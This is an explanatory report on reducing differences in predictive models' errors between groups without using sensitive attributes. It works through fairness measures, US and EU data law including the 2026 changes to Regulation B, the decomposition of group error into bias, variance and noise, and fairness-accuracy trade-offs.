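# Fair prediction with limited data: reducing error for groups without using sensitive attributes

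## The prediction problem, the fairness measures and the legal limits on data

Research on fair prediction studies how a predictive model's errors differ between groups of people. Lenders use such models to estimate whether an applicant will repay, hospitals to estimate which patients will become seriously ill, and employers to rank candidates. The models learn from past records, and many make more errors for some groups than for others. Lenders and hospitals trying to reduce differences by race can only partly measure them. US law bars lenders from asking most applicants their race and from considering race in their decisions. Hospitals have more freedom to record race or ethnicity, but the field may be blank or wrong for many patients.

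Race, sex and age are sensitive attributes, meaning that law or policy restricts their use in decisions. Permitted variables that carry some information about them, such as surname or postcode, are called proxies. Removing a sensitive attribute from a model therefore leaves some information about it in the proxies, and does not by itself make the model equally accurate for everyone.

### Measuring a model group by group

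Suppose a lender has records of 1,000 past applicants, 800 from group A and 200 from group B, and a model that recommends approval whenever it predicts repayment. The hypothetical counts below assume that the lender knows whether every applicant would have repaid, though real lenders don't know this about the people they refused.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 800 | 200 |
| Would repay | 600 | 120 |
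| Would repay, and the model approves | 540 | 90 |
| Would default | 200 | 80 |
| Would default, and the model approves | 40 | 20 |

Write y = 1 for an applicant who repays and y = 0 for one who defaults, ŷ for the model's prediction and g for the group. The group error is the share of a group's members whom the model gets wrong:

err(g) = P(ŷ ≠ y | g)

In group A the model rejects 60 people who would have repaid and approves 40 who default, so the group error is 100/800 = 12.5%. In group B it is (30 + 20)/200 = 25%. The error over all applicants is 150/1,000 = 15%, which is close to group A's because four fifths of the records come from group A. When a model predicts a quantity, such as next year's cost of care, instead of a yes or no, the error is an average loss (the squared error, for instance) instead of the share of mistakes.

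The error gap is the difference between the group errors, |err(A) − err(B)| = 25 − 12.5 = 12.5 percentage points. The worst-group error is the largest group error, max err(g) = 25%. The two measures can move in opposite directions. If a lender makes its model worse for group A until its error there reaches 25%, it closes the gap without helping anyone. If it finds better data, it might reduce the error to 5% for group A and 20% for group B. Both groups would gain and the worst-group error would fall, but the gap would widen to 15 points.

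Demographic parity ignores mistakes and looks only at decisions. It requires that favourable predictions be equally frequent in every group:

P(ŷ = 1 | A) = P(ŷ = 1 | B)

Here the model approves 580/800 = 72.5% of group A and 110/200 = 55% of group B, so it misses parity by 17.5 points. The calculation doesn't require knowing who repaid, so demographic parity is the easiest of the measures to compute from ordinary business records.

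Equalized odds brings the outcome back in. It requires that the true-positive rate (the share of repayers whom the model approves) and the false-positive rate (the share of defaulters whom it approves) be the same across groups:

P(ŷ = 1 | y, A) = P(ŷ = 1 | y, B), for y = 1 and for y = 0

The true-positive rate is 540/600 = 90% for group A and 90/120 = 75% for group B. The false-positive rate is 40/200 = 20% for group A and 20/80 = 25% for group B. In group B, the model therefore turns away a larger share of good borrowers and lends to a larger share of those who will fail to repay.

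These requirements conflict whenever the groups differ in how often they repay. In the example, 75% of group A repays and 60% of group B. A perfect model would approve exactly those people, which satisfies equalized odds but misses demographic parity by 15 points. More generally, if a share p of a group repays, the model approves a share t·p + f·(1 − p) of it, where t is the true-positive rate and f the false-positive rate. Equalized odds requires t and f to be equal across groups, so the approval rates differ by (t − f)(p_A − p_B). This difference is zero only if the groups repay equally often or if t = f. A model with t = f approves repayers and defaulters at the same rate, so it is useless as a predictor.

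Equalized odds does not make the group errors equal either. If both groups have a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 20%, group A's error stays at 12.5% while group B's is 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 20% = 14%, because group B contains more defaulters and the model misclassifies defaulters more often than repayers. A developer who wants to make a model "fair" has to choose which of these quantities to equalise, and doing so usually lowers accuracy somewhat.

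These figures are estimates, and they are imprecise for small groups. The standard error of a group error e measured on n records is √(e(1 − e)/n). For group B that is about 3 percentage points, so the 95% interval is roughly 19% to 31%, and for group A the interval is about 10% to 15%. The true-positive rate of group B is estimated from only 120 repayers, and its interval is 67% to 83%. A lender with 20 applicants from a group could still compute every measure above, but the estimates would be so imprecise that it would learn very little from them.

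### When the attribute is used, and what can be missing

A developer can use the sensitive attribute in training, while fitting the model to past records. If each record has a group label, the developer can track each group's error, give more weight to a group with few records, or reject a candidate model whose error gap between groups is too wide. When the finished model receives a new case, a group-aware model takes the person's group as an input and a group-blind model does not, even if its developer used group labels in training. Compliance staff, a regulator or an outside researcher can check the decisions afterward by comparing them across groups.

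The label may be available at one of these moments and absent at the others. An American mortgage lender records the race of most applicants because it has to report it, but is not allowed to use it in the model that scores them. A hospital might train a model on a research dataset with carefully recorded ethnicity, then run it in a clinic that records none. A small firm that buys a finished model may have had no influence on its training and can only check the model afterwards.

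Data can also fall short in different ways. The lender may have too few records of a group, as with the 200 applicants from group B. It may have weak variables, which do not separate good risks from bad ones in that group. Or it may lack the group labels. A data source, meaning any institution or dataset that can supply what is missing, may solve only one of these problems.

More records reduce the noise. Four times as many applicants from group B would halve the standard error of the group's measured error and give the model more to learn from, provided the added applicants resemble the lender's own. If the variables are weak, the lender needs better variables rather than more records. Suppose 100 members of group B have identical credit files and 30 of them will default. A model that uses only the files must give all 100 the same answer. Its best answer is to approve them all, which is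 wrong for 30. Ten thousand more files of the same kind would not change that proportion. Adding records of rent payments might reduce it, if they helped distinguish some of the 30 from the rest.

Without group labels, the lender cannot compute any of the measures above, so it cannot tell which of the other shortages it has. The missing labels do not by themselves make the predictions worse. A survey, a public register or another institution may supply them, or the lender may infer them from names and addresses, which introduces errors.

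### Credit law in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 originally barred lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status. Congress added race, colour, religion, national origin and age in 1976. Regulation B implements the Act. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) has been responsible for the regulation since 2011, but most car dealers remain under the Federal Reserve's version.

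The regulation has separate rules for asking about sensitive attributes and for using them. A creditor generally may not ask about an applicant's race, colour, religion, national origin or sex. The official commentary, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.5*, sets out the main exceptions. Lenders covered by the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act must collect race, ethnicity and sex for certain loans secured on a home, and lenders covered by the small-business rules must collect the same facts about a firm's principal owners. A creditor may also ask as part of a formal self-test of its compliance.

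The rule on use is stricter. Under § 1002.6(b)(9) of the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), a creditor may not consider race or the other listed traits "in any aspect of a credit transaction" unless the law permits or requires it. The creditor also may not consider an applicant's refusal to give the information. The Act makes an exception for age, which a statistically sound scoring system may take into account.

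A mortgage lender therefore has the group label on file and can use it to check predictions, but not to make them. For most credit cards and personal loans, nobody records the label. The mortgage data cover applications and decisions but not later repayment, so a researcher can compare approval rates by race to test demographic parity, but needs another source to compute group error or equalized odds.

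Training is the unsettled case because the regulation does not specify whether a developer "considers" race by using it to choose between two models when neither takes race as an input.

Until July 2026 Regulation B gave lenders a reason to make such comparisons, because it recognised an "effects test", the credit version of what American lawyers call disparate impact. Under that doctrine, a policy that is neutral on its face can be unlawful if it disproportionately harms a protected group without adequate justification, whatever the lender intended. *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025), a paper on consumer-protection law and algorithms, calls the doctrine the cornerstone of fair lending law and describes a test in three parts. In the usual form, the challenger shows a disproportionate effect, the lender shows that the policy serves a legitimate business need, and the challenger may still win by pointing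 to a less discriminatory way of meeting that need. The last step matters most for a model builder, because a plaintiff could point to another model that predicts repayment equally well with a smaller gap between groups, which gives the lender a reason to look for one first.

The CFPB removed the effects test in a final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), which also adds a statement that the Act does not recognise the test. The rule was published on 22 April 2026 and took effect on 21 July. The CFPB argues mainly from the Act's wording. The Supreme Court has found disparate-impact liability in laws that refer to the consequences of an action, such as the Fair Housing Act, which forbids anyone to refuse to sell or rent, or "otherwise make unavailable", a dwelling because of race. ECOA forbids discrimination "on the basis of" listed traits and has no comparable phrase.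 When the Federal Reserve added the effects test to the regulation in the 1970s, it relied on committee reports, including a 1976 Senate report under which courts and agencies were "free to look at the effects of a creditor's practices". The CFPB's view is that a committee report cannot establish disparate-impact liability when the statute's text does not.

Most of the roughly 64,500 comments on the proposal came from individuals, and a majority opposed it. Opponents pointed out that the Supreme Court had also found disparate-impact liability in a section of the Fair Housing Act that does not mention effects, that the Ninth Circuit had directly held that ECOA allows such claims, and that Congress had rejected bills in 1995 and 1997 to limit the Act to intentional discrimination. The CFPB replied to the first point that the housing section appears alongside an exemption for appraisers, which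 would be pointless if the section covered only intentional discrimination, and that ECOA has no similar exemption. This difference between the statutes is real, but it does not refute the Ninth Circuit's decision, and the CFPB itself accepts that courts ultimately decide what a statute means.

Other federal bodies have taken the same position. The Justice Department's *Whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act Creates Disparate-Impact Liability* (2026), an opinion of 12 June for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), concludes that the Act covers only intentional discrimination. On 7 August, according to Husch Blackwell's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact and "Unfair Discrimination" Enforcement* (2026), the FTC issued its *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims*, which commits the agency to bring no more disparate-impact claims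 in any context. The FTC will still pursue lenders for intentional discrimination under the Act, and it has loosened compliance obligations that earlier settlements placed on two car-dealer groups and one individual.

Two lawsuits challenge the CFPB's rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance, Rise Economy and two companies with a commercial interest in the matter filed the first in the District of Columbia on 27 May 2026. BLDS does statistical analyses for financial institutions (Consumer Finance Monitor, *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule*, 2026), and SolasAI develops software. According to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), the plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, and the written arguments will not be complete until 12 January 2027. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers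 filed the second suit in Massachusetts on 29 October (Rouzer, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, 2026).

According to its case page for *Sixela Investment Group v. Hope Federal Credit Union* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked the Fifth Circuit appeal court to hold that ECOA authorises no disparate-impact claims. On 4 August the court upheld judgment for the defendants. The Chamber's summary describes a ruling on the trial judge's discretion and mentions no holding on the Act's scope.

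The effects test remains in force outside ECOA, under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws, as Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* (2026) warns creditors. A mortgage lender therefore still faces it nationwide, while a card issuer's exposure depends largely on where its customers live. American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* (2026) names California, Massachusetts and New Jersey among the states with strict anti-discrimination rules. California's legislature has since passed a bill to step up enforcement in lending and housing, according to Place's *As feds retreat, California boosts fair-lending enforcement* (2026).

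New Jersey has gone furthest in codifying the disparate-impact doctrine. Its Division on Civil Rights adopted a full disparate-impact regulation on 15 December 2025 that covers home lending, and state officials interpret its provisions on automated decision tools as applying to lenders. The Mortgage Bankers Association sued to block it on 3 September 2026. According to Romero (2026), in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*, the association objects that the rule lets a challenger rely on national or census figures instead of data on the lender's own applicants, does not require the challenger to show that a gap is statistically meaningful, and makes the lender prove that no less discriminatory alternative existed. If the association reads the rule correctly, a lender in New Jersey has more reason than before to know its own error gap, while federal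 agencies have stopped asking for it.

### The European Union

In European law, Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Regulation (EU) 2016/679, prohibits processing "special categories" of personal data unless an exception applies, whether or not the data are used to make a decision. The categories include racial or ethnic origin, religious belief, political opinion, trade-union membership, health, sexual orientation, and genetic and some biometric data. They do not include sex or age, so a European bank can usually check its model for a gap between men and women under the ordinary data-protection rules, but it needs an Article 9 exception to check for a gap between ethnic groups. Inferring ethnicity from other data does not easily avoid this requirement, because the EU's Court of Justice held in 2022 that Article 9 also covers data that indirectly reveal a special category.

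Explicit consent is one exception to the prohibition. Another covers processing that EU or national law authorises for reasons of substantial public interest. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, builds on this second exception. Article 10(5) originally let providers of high-risk AI systems, which include most credit scoring of individuals, process special-category data where they strictly needed it to detect and correct bias. Article 4a, in force since 27 July 2026, now governs this use. The European Commission proposed the article in November 2025 to extend the permission to organisations that deploy AI systems, and to systems and models outside the high-risk class.

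The 2024 Act attached strict conditions to this permission. The provider must be unable to detect and correct bias with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data. It must put technical limits on re-use of the sensitive data, apply up-to-date security and privacy protection such as pseudonymisation, and control and document who has access. It may not pass the sensitive data to other parties. It must record why it needed them, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.

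Of the three moments, this permission covers training and checking. It does not extend to giving a model people's ethnicity at prediction. The bar on passing data to other parties also matters for any scheme in which several institutions pool what they know about a small group. Even where processing is permitted, the data may not exist. France, for example, keeps no official statistics on race, so a French lender that wanted to check its model by ethnicity would first have to ask people for theirs.

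### Whether to collect the labels

The main argument for collecting the sensitive attribute is that it lets people check for differences in error between groups. Without labels, nobody can compute these differences, which makes them hard to correct or to prove in court. Many who wrote to the CFPB against its rule argued that intent is especially difficult to establish when an automated model makes the decision. Mortgage records include race, and Rouzer cites findings that applicants of colour are refused home loans more often than white applicants with similar credit scores and incomes. No one could make this comparison for a product whose lenders never record race. Lenders also have their own reasons to want demographic information. Several industry commenters who welcomed the end of the effects test still asked the CFPB to confirm that they could keep estimating the demographic make-up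 of their applicants.

The main arguments against collecting sensitive data are privacy, cost and the risk of misuse. A file that lists people's ethnicity or religion can leak, and its owner can later use it for a purpose that the people in it never agreed to. In May 2026, the CFPB cut back the small-business lending data it requires. Its *12 CFR Part 1002* cites the burden on lenders as the reason, and reports that they no longer have to supply prices, reasons for refusal or detailed racial and ethnic subcategories. Researchers can therefore no longer use those data to see whether two groups pay different rates, or whether an average for a broad category hides a badly served group inside it.

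The deeper objection is to what lenders do with the results. The CFPB feared that the effects test would lead creditors to consider prohibited traits "in developing policies and procedures", meaning in training. The FTC quotes Justice Antonin Scalia's opinion in a 2009 employment case, which said that disparate-impact rules put a "racial thumb on the scales" because they push employers to consider racial outcomes when making decisions. Using the label only for checking does not answer this objection, since a check that could never change a model would have little point. Opponents of the rule replied that the CFPB had given no example of lenders doing this, and that approving one person for credit does not mean refusing another, as it does with university places.

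The strength of the objection depends on the remedy. If the hypothetical lender finds that its model errs twice as often for group B and buys rent-payment records for all applicants, it applies the same rule to everyone and no one has to end up worse off. Lowering the approval threshold for group B alone would treat two people with identical files differently because of their group, which § 1002.6(b)(9) forbids. The legal argument is mainly about methods that fall between these two, which use group labels in training to produce a group-blind model.

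The FTC also complains about the evidence. Where no one has recorded race, its own investigators and others have inferred it from surnames and addresses, and critics say this method has high error rates for racial minorities. This is a sound argument against relying on guesses, and if anything it favours recording people's actual race.

Recorded labels are also flawed, because people may decline to give them. Suppose 120 of the 200 applicants in group B state their group and 80 do not, and the model errs on 24 of the 120 who do and 26 of the 80 who do not. The true group error is 50/200 = 25%. A check that uses only the stated labels would give 24/120 = 20%, and the lender could not tell from its own records that this figure was too low.

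## Why a model predicts worse for one group than another

The hypothetical lender's model errs twice as often for group B as for group A. The model may be too simple to fit group B, the lender may have too few records for the group, or the variables may predict its outcomes poorly. *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) splits a group's error into parts that match these three explanations, which statisticians call bias, variance and noise. Each part needs a different remedy, so a lender that misjudges which one is largest can pay for data that don't reduce the group's error.

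### Bias, variance and noise

Suppose the lender could draw many training sets of the same size from the same population and fit a model to each. For an applicant with variables x in group g, y* is the best prediction anyone could make from x and g, and ŷ is the prediction of one fitted model. The main prediction, ỹ, is the average of all the fitted models' predictions, or their majority vote if the answer is yes or no.

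- Noise, N, is the expected loss of y* measured against what actually happens.
- Bias, B, is the loss of ỹ measured against y*.
- Variance, V, is the average loss of ŷ measured against ỹ.

Averaged over the members of a group, these add up to the group error, and the error gap is the sum of the differences:

err(g) = N(g) + B(g) + V(g)

gap = |(N_A − N_B) + (B_A − B_B) + (V_A − V_B)|

With squared error, the terms add up to the total error. With yes-or-no predictions, some terms can be negative, because a model that departs from the best prediction is sometimes right by luck. If 30 of 100 applicants with identical files will default, a model that rejects all 100 is wrong about the other 70. Its 70% error rate is 100 percentage points from bias minus 30 from noise.

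A large difference in bias means that the type of model suits one group better than the other. For example, a straight-line model may fit well over the incomes common in group A but badly over those common in group B, in which case a more flexible model would help. A large difference in variance usually means that one group has too few records for the model's complexity, so more records would help. A difference in variance can also arise when two groups share one fitted model. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* points out that the same sampling error in the model can increase prediction error more for one group than the other, because the groups' variables have different distributions.

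Noise can differ between groups even if the lender has unlimited records and an ideal model. Suppose the best possible prediction is wrong 5% of the time for applicants with clear files and 40% of the time for those with ambiguous files. If 80% of group A and 50% of group B have clear files, the lowest possible error rates are 12% for A and 22.5% for B. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, warn that such a gap is normal in large, representative datasets and is not by itself evidence of a badly built model. Chen and colleagues prove that if noise differs between groups, a model can have equal expected errors only if it gets more information, such as new variables, or has bias or variance that the best model would not have.

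They conclude that developers should find out what causes a gap before they force a model to close it. A developer can estimate variance by refitting the model to random resamples of the records, but no method separates noise from bias without further assumptions about the data. Comparing models is easier because noise is the same for every model that uses the same variables. If changing the model alters the gap by more than variance explains, the rest of the change comes from bias.

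Seedat, Bica and colleagues (2022), in *Data-IQ*, estimate noise for each person. They save a model at several stages of training and record the probability P that each version gives to the person's true outcome. They measure noise as the average of P(1 − P) across versions. Changes in P from stage to stage indicate uncertainty that more records could reduce. If P stays at 0.5, the noise measure is at its maximum of 0.25, and the developer should look for a variable that tells such people apart. But P can also stay at 0.5 because the model is too simple, so a high value doesn't rule out bias.

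*FairTree* (2026), an auditing method, also compares "bias" and "variance" between groups, but it uses "variance" to mean the spread of one model's errors across people. A wide spread can come from noise as easily as from too few records.

### Income, mortality and book reviews

Chen and colleagues tried the decomposition on three prediction tasks and found a different mixture in each.

The first study used US census records of 32,561 people to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000. Its model was a random forest, which combines many decision trees, and was not given the person's sex. The model missed 44.8% of high-earning women and 38.8% of high-earning men, and wrongly predicted a high income for 3.3% of lower-earning women and 11.1% of lower-earning men. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 records cut the gap in missed high earners by 40%. From fitted curves, the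 researchers estimated that unlimited records would leave that gap at about 4 percentage points and would not shrink the gap in wrong high-income predictions, which would stay at about 8 points.

Noise probably explains much of the remaining gap in error. One estimate put the lowest achievable error between 10% and 19% for men and between 4% and 7% for women. A difference is expected because about 30% of the men and 10% of the women had high incomes, so a model that predicted a low income for everyone would be right for about 90% of the women. The researchers also searched for subgroups where the gap was unusually wide. Among executives and managers, the model wrongly predicted low incomes for 41.2% of high-earning women and 15.7% of high-earning men, so a finer classification of managerial jobs might help.

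The mortality study used notes from the first 48 hours of intensive care for 25,879 patients in a Boston hospital. The model's error was lowest for Hispanic patients, who supplied about 3% of the records, even though white patients supplied 71%. It was highest for patients whose ethnicity was listed as "Other." Differences in death rates don't explain this pattern either, because Black and Hispanic patients died at similar rates (10.9% and 10.3%) but the model's errors for them differed widely. Among cancer patients, the error ranged from 12% to 30% across ethnic groups. A learning curve suggested that more cancer records would not necessarily reduce the error for every group. The researchers therefore recommended collecting laboratory results and fuller histories, but did not test whether these would help.

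Book reviews gave the clearest case of a shortage of records. The task was to predict a reader's rating from the text of a review, and only 18% of the 13,244 reviews were of books by women. The mean squared error was 0.358 for books by women and 0.224 for books by men. The researchers then switched to a simpler linear model, kept the number of reviews of men's books at 1,939, and increased the number for women's books from a tenth of that to 1,939. The error for women's books fell far below the error for men's.

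### How group error falls as records are added

To forecast what more data would achieve, Chen and colleagues fitted a learning curve to each group, in which error falls as a power of the group's own number of records towards a floor. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, added a term for everyone's records. In simplified notation, their curve is:

err(g) ≈ s/n_g^p + t/n^q + d

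Here n_g is the number of training records from the group and n is the number from all groups. The first term covers what the model can learn only from the group's own records, and the second covers what it can learn from anyone's. The floor d is the error that would remain with unlimited records, including noise and any bias that more data would not remove. The values of s, t and d vary by group. Rolf and colleagues used the same powers p and q for every group in their theory but let them differ when they fitted real data. They also applied the curve only above a minimum number of records from the group.

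They derive a curve of this form for a simple case in which two groups have the same straight-line relation between variables and outcome, except that one group's line is higher. Records from both groups help to estimate the slope, but only a group's own records help to estimate the height of its line. The extra error from misjudging the height therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/n_g, while the error from misjudging the slope shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n.

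In a numerical example, s = 2, t = 1, p = q = 0.5 and d = 0.05, and 400 of the 10,000 records come from the group.

| | n_g | n | Group term | Shared term | Floor | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 400 | 10,000 | 0.100 | 0.010 | 0.05 | 0.160 |
| Add 1,200 records of the group | 1,600 | 11,200 | 0.050 | 0.009 | 0.05 | 0.109 |
| Add 1,200 records of others | 400 | 11,200 | 0.100 | 0.009 | 0.05 | 0.159 |

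Adding records from the group reduces its error from 0.16 to about 0.11, while adding the same number from other people leaves it at about 0.16. Even unlimited records from other people could not bring it below 0.15. The benefit of adding the group's own records also shrinks quickly, so reaching an error of 0.07 would take about 20,000 of them. No number of records would bring the error below 0.05. That would require better variables, or a more flexible model if part of the remaining error is bias.

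Rolf and colleagues fitted the curve to five datasets: photographs, skin lesions, book reviews, online courses and the census incomes. The curve followed the general trend of each group's error, but the individual parameters were unreliable. The fitted p was 0.47 for photographs of animals, close to the value in the example, and the other group's records contributed almost nothing. It was 0.074 for reviews of history books, so four times as many records would shrink the group term by only about 10%. When p is that small, the group term is nearly constant and hard to distinguish from the floor in the data. The fitted floor was 0.41 rating points for history reviews and practically zero for fantasy reviews, where its standard deviation was 0.72.

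The researchers advise against reading the parameters literally. When they used ten random pilot samples of book reviews to decide how to divide a sampling budget of 40,000 between the two genres, the recommended share for one genre ranged from almost nothing to 82%. Chen and colleagues demonstrated a similar problem with error floors on artificial data whose true noise they knew. A developer can therefore use the curve to judge whether adding records still helps, but should not rely on it to predict how low the error will eventually go.

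### Tests since 2025

Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, refitted the curve and found it even less stable. For one sex in a set of chest X-rays, the estimate of one parameter was about 3,137, with a standard deviation of 13,746. They attribute this to groups that gain nothing from more of their own records, which leaves no downward trend to fit. The curve can represent such groups by setting s to zero, but then every value of p fits equally well.

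Their main experiment kept the training set the same size and varied one group's share from 0% to 100%. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on positive and on negative cases. For chest X-rays, the fitted change in balanced accuracy over the whole range was less than half a percentage point when they grouped patients by sex or as white and non-white. For skin lesion photographs, it was 5.8 points when they grouped images by sex and 12.9 points when they grouped them by source collection. For online comments, it was 9.4 points when they grouped comments by whether they mentioned sexual orientation.

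The difference between the model's internal representations of the two groups predicted how much a group would gain. The group's rarity in the original training data did not, and neither its initial accuracy nor its share of positive cases did so consistently. The researchers compared the representations of people with the same outcome using total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. They also proved that if this distance is at most ε and two models use the same fixed representation, changing the groups' shares can alter a group's balanced accuracy by no more than 2ε plus the change in overall accuracy. A distance of 0.02 thus limits the effect beyond the change in overall accuracy to 4 percentage points.

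These results apply most directly to developers adapting an existing model, because they can measure the distance before buying data. Every record added for one group replaced a record from the other, so the results do not show that extra records are useless.

In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) removed 20%, 80% or all of the disadvantaged group from the training data of seven datasets, but kept the group in the test data. Removing 80% of the women from the census data raised the gap in true-positive rates only from 8 to 9 percentage points, but removing all of them raised it to 21. In most of the other datasets, even complete removal made little difference. The census result fits a learning curve in which a group's first records reduce error the most. However, these experiments measured the gap between groups, which can stay the same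 while both groups' errors rise.

### Wrong labels

Everything so far assumes the recorded outcomes are correct. Suppose that 100 members of group B have identical files and 60 of them repay, but the lender's records wrongly list a quarter of those 60 as defaulters, so they show 45 repayments and 55 defaults. A model trained on these records rejects all 100 people and is wrong about 60 of them. With correct records, it would approve everyone and be wrong about 40. Adding more records with the same fault only reinforces the wrong decision. The lender's tests use the same faulty records, so they measure an error rate of 45% instead of the true 60%.

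If the data also include 400 members of group A who have the same file, repay equally often and have correct records, the combined records contain 285 repayments among 500 people, or 57%. A model that cannot distinguish the groups then approves everyone, and group B avoids the harm. But if postcodes or surnames reveal the group, a flexible model can still learn the false pattern for group B alone.

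*A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) describes experiments with medical images in which researchers relabelled 25% of one group's positive cases as negative. They found no statistically significant loss of accuracy where a model could not easily tell the groups apart. As the groups became easier to distinguish, accuracy fell, mainly for the mislabelled group.

Ceccon and colleagues found that wrong labels did far more harm than missing records. When they relabelled 20% of the high-earning women in the census data as low earners, the gap in true-positive rates between men and women rose from 8 to 21 points, as much as when they removed every woman. The same kind of mislabelling in a set of chest X-rays raised the gap from 1 point to 9. The effect was much weaker in two datasets whose variables only roughly indicated a person's race.

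They also suggest that when 20% of a group's positive labels are wrong, it may be better to leave the group out of training. Leaving it out narrowed the gap in six of eight comparisons, but in most of them the change was smaller than the variation between runs. There is better evidence for checking a group's labels before collecting more of its records. A small set of reliable labels may be useful even if the rest are faulty. *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* (2025) studied breast-density classification from mammograms and found that performance for the groups differed notably depending on whether the researchers set the model's decision threshold on correctly labelled data.

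### Different relations between variables and outcome

Even with correct labels, a shared model can predict worse for one group if people with identical files repay at different rates in different groups. Suppose 400 members of group A and 100 members of group B have identical files, and 70% of group A and 40% of group B repay. The pooled repayment rate is 64%, so a group-blind model approves everyone and is wrong for 30% of group A and 60% of group B. If the lender adds 900 group B records with the same file and repayment rate, the pooled rate falls to just under 49%. The model then rejects everyone and is wrong for 70% of group A and 40% of group B. The added records lower the error for group B but raise it for group A, although under the learning curve more data should lower the error for both.

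Pfohl and colleagues call this outcome shift, and they call the reverse case presentation shift. There the outcome comes first and its effects differ by group, as when a disease produces different symptoms in two groups. In both cases a person's group gives information about the outcome that the other variables lack, so a group-aware model should predict better. If the other variables relate to the outcome in the same way in both groups, and the groups differ only in how common each kind of file is, knowing the group does not improve the best possible prediction.

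Chen and colleagues would call the group-blind lender's extra error bias, because their definition of the best prediction takes the group into account. A more flexible model cannot remove this error without the group or a proxy for it, but the lender could look for the reason behind the difference in repayment. If members of group B with this file more often have irregular work, for example, a record of working hours might account for their lower repayment rate, and the lender could use that record for all applicants.

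Besides raising legal problems, using group membership directly can make predictions less accurate, because the model must then learn each group's pattern from that group's own records. Rolf and colleagues found that including group attributes among the variables could make error rise more steeply for groups with very few records. When Chen and colleagues fitted a separate model to each group in preliminary tests, error rose for both groups because neither model could learn from the other group's records.

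## How much accuracy group fairness costs

A lender that has bought all the records and variables it can afford still has to choose among the many models that can use those variables. Some make more errors than necessary for both groups, so the lender can replace them without increasing errors in either group. Among the rest, the lender can narrow the error gap between the groups only by accepting more errors in at least one of them.

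### The fairness-accuracy frontier

Liang, Lu and Mu (2023), in *Algorithm Design*, represent each model as a point on a graph, with one group's error on each axis. These points form the feasible set. The lender can also choose between two models at random for each applicant, which gives a point on the line segment between the two models' points, so the feasible set is convex.

One error pair (e_A, e_B) improves on another (e′_A, e′_B) if neither group's error is higher, the gap is no wider, and at least one of these three quantities is smaller:

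e_A ≤ e′_A, e_B ≤ e′_B and |e_A − e_B| ≤ |e′_A − e′_B|

The fairness-accuracy frontier is the set of attainable pairs of group error rates that no other attainable pair improves on. Errors of 5% and 20% are both lower than errors of 12.5% and 25%, but they do not count as an improvement because the gap between the groups is wider. Both pairs could therefore lie on the same frontier, and the lender would have to decide whether a narrower gap was worth more errors in both groups. Someone who wants the lowest average error and someone who wants the smallest gap may choose different points, but each can find their preferred point on the frontier.

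Whether a frontier contains two such pairs depends on the variables, which Liang and colleagues call inputs. The relevant comparison is between the model with the lowest attainable error for group A and the one with the lowest attainable error for group B.

- Inputs are group-balanced if each group has the lower error under its own best model.
- Inputs are group-skewed if the same group has the lower error under both models.

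With group-balanced inputs, the frontier runs from one group's best model to the other's, and moving along it lowers one group's error while raising the other's. No change that raises both errors is then justified, even if it narrows the gap. With group-skewed inputs, the frontier continues past the disadvantaged group's best model to the point with the smallest gap, and both groups' errors rise along this extra stretch as the gap narrows.

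Liang and colleagues use frequent changes of address to illustrate group balance. High-income borrowers may move for better jobs, and low-income borrowers because of evictions. Suppose that treating frequent moves as a good sign gives an error of 20% for high-income borrowers and 80% for low-income ones, and treating them as a bad sign reverses the figures. Using each rule for a random half of applicants gives both groups an error of 50%. Each group has a lower error under a different rule, so any move towards equality lowers the error for one of them.

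Inputs thus tend to be group-balanced when the groups need different models, and group-skewed when one model suits both but predicts one group better. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney, 2025) gives the exact boundary between the two cases for linear regression with squared error. Suppose noise contributes 3 to group A's error and 1 to group B's. If A's best model adds 4 to B's error, B's total is 5, which is above A's 3, and the inputs are group-balanced. If it adds only 1, B's total is 2, so B has the lower error even under A's best model, and the inputs are group-skewed.

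### A signal that is right more often for one group

Suppose Blue and Red are equally large groups, and half the members of each would repay a loan. The lender has one variable, a signal of whether an applicant will repay. The signal is correct for 90% of Blue applicants and 70% of Red applicants, and within each group it is equally accurate for repayers and defaulters.

The best group-blind model follows the signal, so it errs on 10% of Blue and 30% of Red. No other model that uses only the signal does better for either group, and Blue has the lower error, so the inputs are group-skewed. The lender can narrow the gap only by relying on the signal less. If the model follows the signal for a random share s of applicants and tosses a coin for the rest, the errors are:

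err(Blue) = 0.1s + 0.5(1 − s) = 0.5 − 0.4s

err(Red) = 0.3s + 0.5(1 − s) = 0.5 − 0.2s

The gap is 0.2s, so it disappears only when s = 0, where both groups have 50% error. Approving everyone also produces these error rates. Narrowing the gap by one percentage point adds one point to Red's error and two to Blue's.

A group-aware model can also follow the signal for every Red applicant but for only half the Blue ones, deciding the other half by coin toss. This raises Blue's error to 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 50% = 30%, the same as Red's. Liang and colleagues prove that when the inputs reveal the group, the feasible set is always a rectangle, because the lender can set each group's error separately. The frontier is then a straight line along which the worse-off group keeps its lowest attainable error. In this example, Red's error stays at 30% while Blue's ranges from 10% to 30%.

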